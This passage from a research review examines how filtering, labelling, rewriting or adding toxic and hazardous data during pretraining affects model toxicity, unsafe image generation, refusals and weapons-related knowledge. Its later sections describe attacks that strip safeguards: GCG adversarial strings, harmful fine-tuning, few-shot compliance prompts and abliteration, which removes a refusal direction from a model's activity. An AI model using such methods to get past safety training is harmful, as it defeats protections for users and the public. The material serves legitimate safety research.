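Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger set of experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They used two corpora: C4, this time without its usual word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tried an "inverse" filter on C4, which removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, and so raised the share of toxic text.

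To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue RealToxicityPrompts and openings that mention gender, race or religion, and again scored the continuations with Perspective. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model to recognise offensive or hateful text and tested it on labelled examples. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 datasets, most of them unrelated to toxicity. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

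| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Below 0.06 removed (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

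Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and lowered identification performance by less than 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 nearly tripled the loss in identification, and most of that loss was on DynaHate, a dataset of hateful text collected in adversarial rounds. Scores on its two test sets fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the other two datasets fell by less than two points. All the models had been fine-tuned on labelled examples of the task, but this evidently did not make up for what the filter had removed.

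The smaller differences call for some caution because Longpre and colleagues report the unfiltered C4 results twice, once with the toxicity filters and once with a set of quality filters, and the two scores on one identification dataset differ by 1.9 points. The averages over all four test sets are almost the same, so the inverse filter's advantage holds against either baseline, as does the large drop on DynaHate.

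Filtering the Pile had similar but smaller effects. The strictest threshold again removed about 40% of the documents, but toxic generation fell by only 31% and toxicity identification by 2.7%. On C4, the old list of obscene words reduced toxic generation by 26%, about as much as Perspective at a threshold of 0.7, but it removed 21% of the documents, compared with 14% for Perspective.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that, during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text, and deal with toxic output later. Other researchers have since developed this argument for keeping toxic text. The evidence for it is somewhat uneven, because the filters reduced toxic generation far more than they reduced identification. A developer who mainly wants a base model that generates little toxic text could reasonably choose a threshold of 0.7 or 0.5. The advice makes more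 sense if later training can easily suppress toxic output but cannot easily restore the ability to recognise it, and these experiments test only whether that ability can be restored.

### Why unrelated skills suffer

It is unclear why removing toxic text should make a model worse at answering questions about Wikipedia articles. Removing any text at all may do some damage. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models got as much training as the others but saw less varied text. They acknowledge that this may explain the loss in question answering.

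A filter's effect on question answering seems to depend on which text it removes as well as how much. Removing the 27% of C4 that looked least like books and Wikipedia raised question-answering scores by 1.2%, whereas removing the most toxic 24% lowered them by 2.0%. The inverse toxicity filter also raised scores, even though it removed 8% of the documents.

Toxic documents also tend to be useful in other ways. In C4 they were about two and a half times as long as usual, and the quality classifier rated them higher than documents with low toxicity. Books are an extreme case because they are long and well edited but often contain swearing, violence and sex. A filter that deletes a whole novel because of a few scenes also deletes a lot of connected, varied prose. Removing the Pile's books, about 7% of the data, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7%, while removing its code and mathematics,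 about 19% of the data, lowered them by 0.1%.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models doesn't seem to come from toxic text in the tests, at least for the blocklist that Ngo and colleagues used. A filtered model would naturally predict such text badly, and they found words from their blocklist in 2.3% of the examples in one language-modelling benchmark. But when they removed such examples from their tests, a model trained on the filtered data remained just as far behind an unfiltered one.

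None of these comparisons includes the most direct control, which is removing an equal amount of non-toxic text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran this test in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using small BERT-style models and a corpus of 100 million words in which a classifier had labelled 3.1% of sentences as toxic. Removing the toxic sentences reduced the models' preference for stereotyped statements and slightly lowered their scores for grammar and basic world knowledge. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered those scores by about as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent. In this experiment, the scores fell because the models had less text, while the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text in particular.

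It would be risky to apply that result directly to large models. A corpus of 100 million words is so small that losing any of it probably hurts, and stereotype bias differs from toxic output. *Dolma* (2024), which documents the public corpus of that name, compared two toxicity filters using models of 1.2 billion parameters. The stricter filter, which removed roughly a third of the text, generally gave better scores on ordinary tasks than one that removed 5.5 to 7.3%. The stricter filter's low threshold for toxicity may have caught a lot of poor web text along with the abuse, so that it worked partly as a quality filter. The side effects of a toxicity filter probably depend more on what else it removes than on the loss of toxic text.

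If so, a more precise method should have fewer side effects. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) finds the individual tokens that make a model toxic and suppresses their effect during training. It finds them using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour, the kind of direct estimate that Rathi and Radford suggested. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models, and a much smaller model could do the estimating.

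### Unsafe images

Toxicity studies can show how strict a filter was, but only roughly how much toxic text remained. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the share of unsafe images in the training data for image generators. They began with 7.94 million captioned images, nearly all AI-generated. The LlavaGuard classifier labelled 1.2% of these as unsafe, in nine categories that include nudity, violence, weapons and hate. The researchers trained one model on the original collection, one on the collection with every unsafe image removed, and two on versions with unsafe images duplicated until they made up 5% or 9.6% of the data. All four models had the same 1.2-billion-parameter design and trained for the same number of steps.

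Each model then produced images for 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they tried to elicit something unsafe.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Unsafe output, safe prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

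Unsafe output rises quickly and then levels off. Friedrich and colleagues describe it with a saturating curve, where p is the unsafe share of the training images in per cent and q is the unsafe share of the output:

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

On this curve, half of the total effect appears by a share of 1.2%, the uncurated collection's original share. The equation has four adjustable numbers and the main experiment used only four different shares, so the curve summarizes the results but is weak evidence for any particular law. An additional model trained with a 0.6% share supports the general shape. On a smaller set of prompts, 18.4% of its output was unsafe, compared with 20.0% at a share of 1.2% and 15.6% at zero. Removing half of the unsafe images therefore achieved less than half of the possible improvement, which makes high recall especially valuable.

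The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of one million raised their share to 9.6% and unsafe output to 26.2%. A random million images with the original 1.2% share led to 21.5% unsafe output, close to the result for the full collection. A filter that removes a given fraction of unsafe images should therefore help about as much with eight million images as with one million, though nobody has checked this at the size of commercial collections.

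The difference between the filtered and unfiltered models also persisted when the researchers repeated the training. Over five runs each, average unsafe output ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% when the training data contained no unsafe images and from 21.6% to 22.0% when 1.2% of the images were unsafe.

Even when the training data contained no images that LlavaGuard had classified as unsafe, 16.6% of the model's output was unsafe. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers on the collection and kept only images that all four considered safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered unsafe output only to 13.6%. Missed images may explain a few points of the remaining unsafe output but probably not most of it, unless all four classifiers overlook the same things. A model trained on 1.5 million real photographs instead of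 AI-generated images still gave 23.1% unsafe output, although LlavaGuard had passed all the photographs as safe.

Part of the floor comes from the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Even the "0%" models used an encoder that its developers had already trained on other data, which had not been through the filter. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to discard unsafe meanings, lowered the floor to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the generator's ability to combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. This is plausible, since a model that can draw a knife, a person and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing, but they reached this conclusion mainly by ruling out alternatives. Estimates of the 0% model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, though each gave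 it a lower rate than the models trained on unsafe images.

Rates of nudity and sexual content in the outputs most closely followed the share of unsafe images in the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent trend. A model needs to have seen something like a naked body to draw one well, but it can make a hateful image by arranging ordinary things. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filters work best on precise targets. Even for nudity, removing every labelled example only reduced the rate from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%.

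Filtering did not measurably reduce quality. The filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same on how closely their images resembled real photographs, how well the images matched their captions and how much people would be expected to like them. This result differs less from the toxic text results than it appears to, because the image filter removed only 1.2% of the data. When Longpre and colleagues removed 2% of C4, question answering also barely changed, but that filter did not reduce toxic generation at all.

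Later training undid much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers had rated safe, and unsafe output rose for every model. Among the models trained on the full collection, it rose most for the one whose training data contained no unsafe images, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model trained on the original collection went from 20.6% to 26.6%, so the advantage of filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

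This fine-tuning repeated the same few images more than 1,600 times, which could have damaged the models in ways that made a classifier mislabel their output. The same schedule did degrade the images produced by a model with the SafeCLIP encoder. But a run one-twentieth as long still raised the standard 0% model's unsafe output by 8.7 points, so damage from repetition is probably not the main cause of the increase. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of whatever was requested, including unsafe content. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, developers should measure safety again after any later training, even on harmless data.

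## Keeping harmful text and labelling or rewriting it

Instead of deleting toxic text, a developer who wants a less toxic model can keep the text with a warning label, have a language model rewrite it, or train on it unchanged and correct the model afterwards. The case for these methods starts from Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on heavily filtered text are worse at recognising toxicity. If correcting a model depends on it having learned a clear concept of what to avoid, filtering could make the finished assistant less safe even though it makes the base model less toxic. Testing this requires comparing models after correction, which the early toxicity experiments mostly did not do.

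### Labelling harmful text

Current labelling methods go back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). They split 1.95 million documents from the Pile into sentences and scored each sentence with Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier. They then put a "good" marker before each sentence that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on all the text, including the markers. At generation time, the prompt ends with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed that marker in training. They call this conditional training. Other researchers had already trained models on labelled documents, but labelling each sentence worked substantially better.

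Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple account of why a label helps. An ordinary model has to infer from the preceding text what kind of document it is continuing. If c is that text, x the next token and f the kind of document, the model's prediction is

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) · p(f | c), summed over every f

The last factor depends only on c, so whoever writes the prompt controls it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model write like Reddit. A model that receives f as a label predicts from p(x | c, f) directly, which gives the prompt less influence.

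Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. Labelling also gave lower toxicity than filtering, which dropped the most toxic documents and repeated the rest to fill the token budget. The labelled model's output stayed closer to GPT-3's than the filtered model's did, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. Filtering beat labelling on one of their other tasks, writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. Labelling from the start worked much better than adding labels only in fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used 1.6 billion tokens.

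Detoxify both assigned the labels and scored the results, so the evaluation shares the classifier's mistakes, as in the studies that used Perspective for both. The models were also tiny, and none was an assistant.

A labelled model has still learned to write toxic text and will do so after the "bad" marker. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, and point out that anyone who downloads the model can manipulate the markers. Castillo and colleagues deal with part of the problem. Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 labels, each indicating whether a particular subject or style is present in the next stretch of text. It reads them through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. The labels steered it more strongly than prompts or edits to internal activity steered comparable open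 models, and they kept working against prompts optimised to counteract them. In these tests, however, the attacker controlled only the model's input, whereas someone with the weights could presumably set the labels to anything.

### Adding toxic text to make a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did without labels and deliberately added toxic text to a clean corpus. Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, and a model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. A model that has seen little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with something unrelated, and suppressing the toxicity would then damage the unrelated concept too. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap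 with any other:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. Entanglement is 0 if v_i is at right angles to all the other directions and 1 if it is the same as, or exactly opposite to, one of them.

They first tested the idea on a toy transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Geometry alone puts a floor under the worst overlap. For N features in M dimensions it is at least

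√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

In practice the features had an entanglement of about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than other features, but the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of them.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model. They used the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4 as clean text for every model, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that the posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture. Because the clean text was constant, differences between mixtures cannot come from having less of it, which was a problem in several of the filtering studies.

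The added posts had little effect on general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on the general exam MMLU was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the internal activity of each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). They then measured how well each probe separated toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one. But the 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which is more useful because steering acts on those heads.

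Steering changes a model's activity while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The researchers picked the 30 heads that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text. At each step of generation they shifted the activity h of each chosen head away from its toxic direction v:

h′ = h − αv

α sets the strength of the shift, and they tried values of 4, 8 and 12. Too large a shift pushes the model into patterns of activity that it never had in training, and its writing gets worse. They measured this damage by the model's loss on ordinary web text.

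The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Each toxicity cell gives two Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, first on ToxiGen (statements about 13 demographic groups) and then on RealToxicityPrompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
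|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
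| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan is clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each kind of correction, it is less toxic than the clean model, sometimes by a wide margin.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same setting raises its loss more. A fairer comparison matches them on loss, which is about the same for the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85). At those settings, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model looks better under weak steering, where it gets about the same RealToxicityPrompts score as the clean model under medium steering, at a lower loss.

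The DPO result is probably the most relevant to developers, who use such methods routinely. After DPO, the 4chan model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's, with almost no difference in loss. The two models barely differed after supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The benefit of training on 4chan data therefore depends heavily on how the developer corrects the model.

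The effect also depends on how much toxic text the pretraining data contains. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of toxic text rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below the clean model's level. With the two kinds of fine-tuning, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. Li and colleagues present 10% as the best share only for models and corpora as small as theirs, and tell developers to find their own. If the cause is that concepts have to share directions inside the model, the effect should change with model size, because larger models have more dimensions to spread concepts over. Li and colleagues tested only one size, so their experiments cannot show by how much.

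Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they describe their work as a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. They compared a cleaned corpus with the same corpus plus 4chan text, and the smallest share of 4chan they tried was 5%, far more than the toxic share of an ordinary web corpus. A developer deciding whether to filter a web crawl for toxicity faces a different choice, and could plausibly find that the crawl contains too little toxic text to produce the benefit.

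The evidence on deliberate attacks is thin. The researchers used GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, it succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The 7.5-point gap between the steered models is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can also run it without steering, and it is then the more toxic of the two.

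Wang and colleagues try to get the benefit of toxic text without making the base model more toxic. They apply loss masking to toxic sentences, as Rathi and Radford did to medical words, and rely on the model learning about those sentences from the ordinary text that follows. To predict a calm reply to an insult, the model has to represent the insult, but it isn't trained to write one.

They trained an almost finished Olmo-1B on about four billion more tokens, 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter, and ran each version three times. Ordinary training on these documents made the model much more toxic. Masking avoided most of this increase, and probes on the model trained with masking recognised toxic comments better than probes on the model trained in the ordinary way. Training only on the harmless sentences from the same documents did not improve recognition, so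 the gain came from the toxic sentences. A second version, which also penalised the model for giving toxic words a high probability, made it worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because the classifier had marked some ordinary language as toxic. The gains remained after a round of instruction tuning. But the experiments covered only the end of pretraining, and nobody has shown that masking works as well over a whole run.

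### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several kinds of new text. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Each version added to the previous one.

The first component was a safety filter that graded documents from 0 (harmless) to 5. Small language models graded poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 7B, which was somewhat better, and a small trained classifier, and took the higher of the two grades. Taking the higher grade catches more harmful text but also gives many harmless documents a grade above 0. The strictest corpus kept only documents graded 0.

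The second component was rewriting, in which a language model turned documents graded 1 to 3 into lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats that explain why the subject is sensitive. One original was a web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was. The rewritten corpus had more than 100 billion tokens.

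The rewriting model turned each document graded 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. Maini and colleagues also had these dialogues turned into articles about the same ethical points, which they call moral education, so that the lesson did not appear only in conversations.

The last component was a harmfulness tag, adapted from the markers that Korbak and colleagues used. The researchers inserted it at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never put it in safe text. The tag makes possible a generation method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag and continues with the most probable of the remaining continuations.

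Right after pretraining, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against the ordinary model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included refusal examples. Afterwards the differences almost disappeared, and Maini and colleagues describe the success rates as near zero. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens refusals, and here it brought the differences back. The ability scores in the table are averages over nine standard tests.

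| Pretraining data | Attack success after benign fine-tuning | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents graded 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse than no filtering, and each addition to the filtering improved it. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. They also warn that training only on safe text risks losing factual knowledge, though their models' ability scores barely changed.

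It is less clear that keeping harmful material caused the improvement. The refusals and moral articles are examples of the behaviour that the attacks measure, so they might have helped just as much in an unfiltered corpus. None of the versions tests this, because every version with added text starts from the filtered corpus. The five-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models is also small enough to be variation between training runs.

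The tags seem to work only if they are used in pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. This matches what Korbak and colleagues found with much smaller models.

### When to introduce the new text

Most of the same team then asked whether the new text has to be present from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three switched from safe text only to the full mixture of rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the fourth trained on safe text throughout.

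The best time to switch depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, switching at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, the safest models were those that had the new text from the start, presumably because SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the tag and those models had trained on the tag the longest. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models.

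GCG attacks on models using SafeBeam succeeded much less often when the switch came at 20% or 60% than when it came at the start or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the timing of the switch made no noticeable difference to how often these attacks succeeded.

Starting early did little harm to the models' abilities. Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2% for the model trained with the new text from the start and 36.1% for the one trained only on safe text, and most of that gap came from one trivia test. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, though SafeBeam made them refuse a few more.

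A model that switches later also sees less of the new text, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because more of the new text did not consistently make models safer. However, the best amount could still be somewhere in the middle, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. Giving every model the same number of rewritten documents at different times would separate the effects of timing and quantity. The study also has no model trained on unfiltered text, so it does not repeat the earlier comparison in which filtering alone did worse than not filtering.

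### Later attacks on the same models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the released *Safety Pretraining* models, an unfiltered one and one they describe as filtered for toxic and harmful text. Both had been instruction-tuned. One attack fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, which is a much harsher test than fine-tuning on mathematics. Another, few-shot prompting, put examples of compliance in the prompt before the real request. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 new requests on both whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work.

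The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and they were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts full of bad examples. Filtering alone slightly lowered resistance in one fine-tuning test, slightly raised it in another, and clearly lowered it against the few-shot prompts. Both models held up fairly well against a version of GCG and against direct manipulation of their internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues got much better results on biology, so they suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. They caution that these models are small and that larger ones may behave differently.

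The versions with rewritten text and tags did better in a separate test. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, used an attack that resembles steering in reverse. It finds a direction v in the model's activity associated with refusing, and removes the activity along it while the model runs:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The attack needs no training, so anyone with an open-weight model can easily use it. Agnihotri and colleagues applied it to six of the *Safety Pretraining* models and counted refusals of 50 harmful requests before and after. The model trained with filtering and rewritten text refused the most requests before the attack but lost many of those refusals. The unfiltered model and the one with filtering alone also lost refusals. Adding tags to the rewritten text made the loss small, and the model trained with the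 full recipe had the smallest loss. The researchers suggest a mixture of methods spreads the signs of danger over many directions, so removing one does less damage.

This supports the full recipe over filtering alone, but not very firmly. Each request accounts for two percentage points, the study reports no error bars, and one of its authors also worked on *Safety Pretraining*. Qwen3-14B, a larger open model from outside the project, refused no fewer requests under the same attack, so a model can resist it without this kind of pretraining.

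## Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has reduced dangerous knowledge more convincingly than it has reduced toxic output or compliance with harmful requests. In experiments on weapons-related science and on medicine, models trained without the relevant text knew less about the subject, and their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed. The size of the reduction is harder to state, because researchers can report the same result as a drop of a third or of three percentage points. How much filtering harms legitimate science is also disputed.

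### Biology in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues tested two main filters on their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but added the classifier in midtraining, so it removed only 4.96% of the midtraining documents. The two filtered models' training data therefore differs only in the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens.

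The biology questions in WMDP cover published science that could also help a weapons programme. One is about which viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) work on both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist would need to know this too. The table gives scores on these questions and on two general tests. Guessing would score about 25% in every row.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
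|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions that other models answered from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 harder questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze format, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (predicting everyday events) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

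The filters removed between 42% and 51% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on the full set and on the harder questions, and nearly all of it in the cloze format. A model that guessed on the 1,076 cloze questions would typically score within about 1.3 points of 25%, and neither filtered model did clearly better than that. The two filters are too close to rank. The strong filter gave lower scores on the full set and in the cloze format, but the weak filter gave lower scores on the harder questions, and each result comes from a single training run.

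The two filtered models still answered about 40% of the full set correctly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they retained some hazardous biology, since always choosing the longest answer would have scored higher. Another experiment also suggests that these scores partly reflect test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues tried to suppress the knowledge further by training filtered models on hazardous papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false information. This often raised the models' scores. False papers should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language made the models better at picking out likely answers.

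The harder questions may understate the effect of filtering. The filters lowered scores on the 405 easier questions by 17 to 24 points, at least about twice the fall on the other 868. A model that relied only on the length or phrasing of the options should not have lost that much. Recognising a plausible answer without seeing the question probably takes some knowledge of biology too. If so, O'Brien and colleagues discarded some evidence of the filters' effect when they excluded the flawed questions.

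They also tried to draw out the knowledge with prompts. One attack put 16 example questions with correct answers before the real question, and another used a version of GCG to find a string of characters that raised scores across many questions. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model under both attacks and resisted them especially well in the cloze format. They were less resistant to the example questions than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text, but more resistant to GCG on average. A prompt cannot draw out a fact the model never learned, but it can supply that fact, and filtering does not protect against this.

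General ability changed little. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one, and O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on school and college biology as similarly minor. The weak-filter model gained seven points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, but a short round of training on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's score by nearly ten. LAMBADA scores seem very sensitive to small changes in the training mix, so the gain shouldn't be credited to the filter.

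### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic, at a size that they describe only as medium. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. With the filter they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They express this relative to guessing:

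relative score = (accuracy with filter − 25) / (accuracy without filter − 25)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report is the share of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing that the filtered model lost. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score.

Measuring from 25% makes sense, because a model that knew nothing would score that much by guessing. But the percentage reduction sounds impressive partly because the unfiltered model knew so little. It scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so each point that the filter removed is more than a tenth of the total. Small errors in the scores also have a larger effect on the percentage. If the 0.4-point margins on the two accuracies are independent standard errors, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

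The same formula, applied to all the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance*, gives reductions of 46% for the strong filter and 42% for the weak one. The two projects therefore look much closer on this measure than in percentage points, where Anthropic's fall is 2.9 and that in *Deep Ignorance* is about 12 or 13. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, called the results similar, which is fair if he meant the relative reduction. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's filter targeted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

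Chen and colleagues checked five harmless abilities. For mathematics, the general exam MMLU, and its chemistry and biology questions, they used the same relative score. For prose and code they used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter)

A score of 1 means no change on either scale. At the chosen threshold, none of the five fell significantly. Mathematics results were noisy: some thresholds appeared to help and others to hurt. When the researchers made the filter too strict, it mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

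### What a 7,000-fold loss of compute means

Neither project shows how the effect changes with model size. Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget. For the largest models, removing medical tokens had the same effect on medical loss as cutting training compute more than 7,000-fold. Removing whole documents matched a cut of about 30-fold.

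To get these figures, Rathi and Radford first plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical articles against their training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales, and joined the points with straight lines. They then took a filtered model trained with compute C and measured its medical loss. Finally, they read off the line how much compute, C_u, an unfiltered model would need to reach that same loss. The slowdown is

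C / C_u

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, not that it knew 7,000 times less medicine.

The number is so large because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss follows the power law

L = A · C^(−a)

and filtering multiplies the loss by k at a given level of compute. The slowdown is then k^(1/a). With an exponent a of 0.05, chosen here only for illustration, a loss 19% above the unfiltered model's gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% above it gives about 7,000. The gap between the two kinds of filtering is real, but much less dramatic in terms of loss than in terms of compute.

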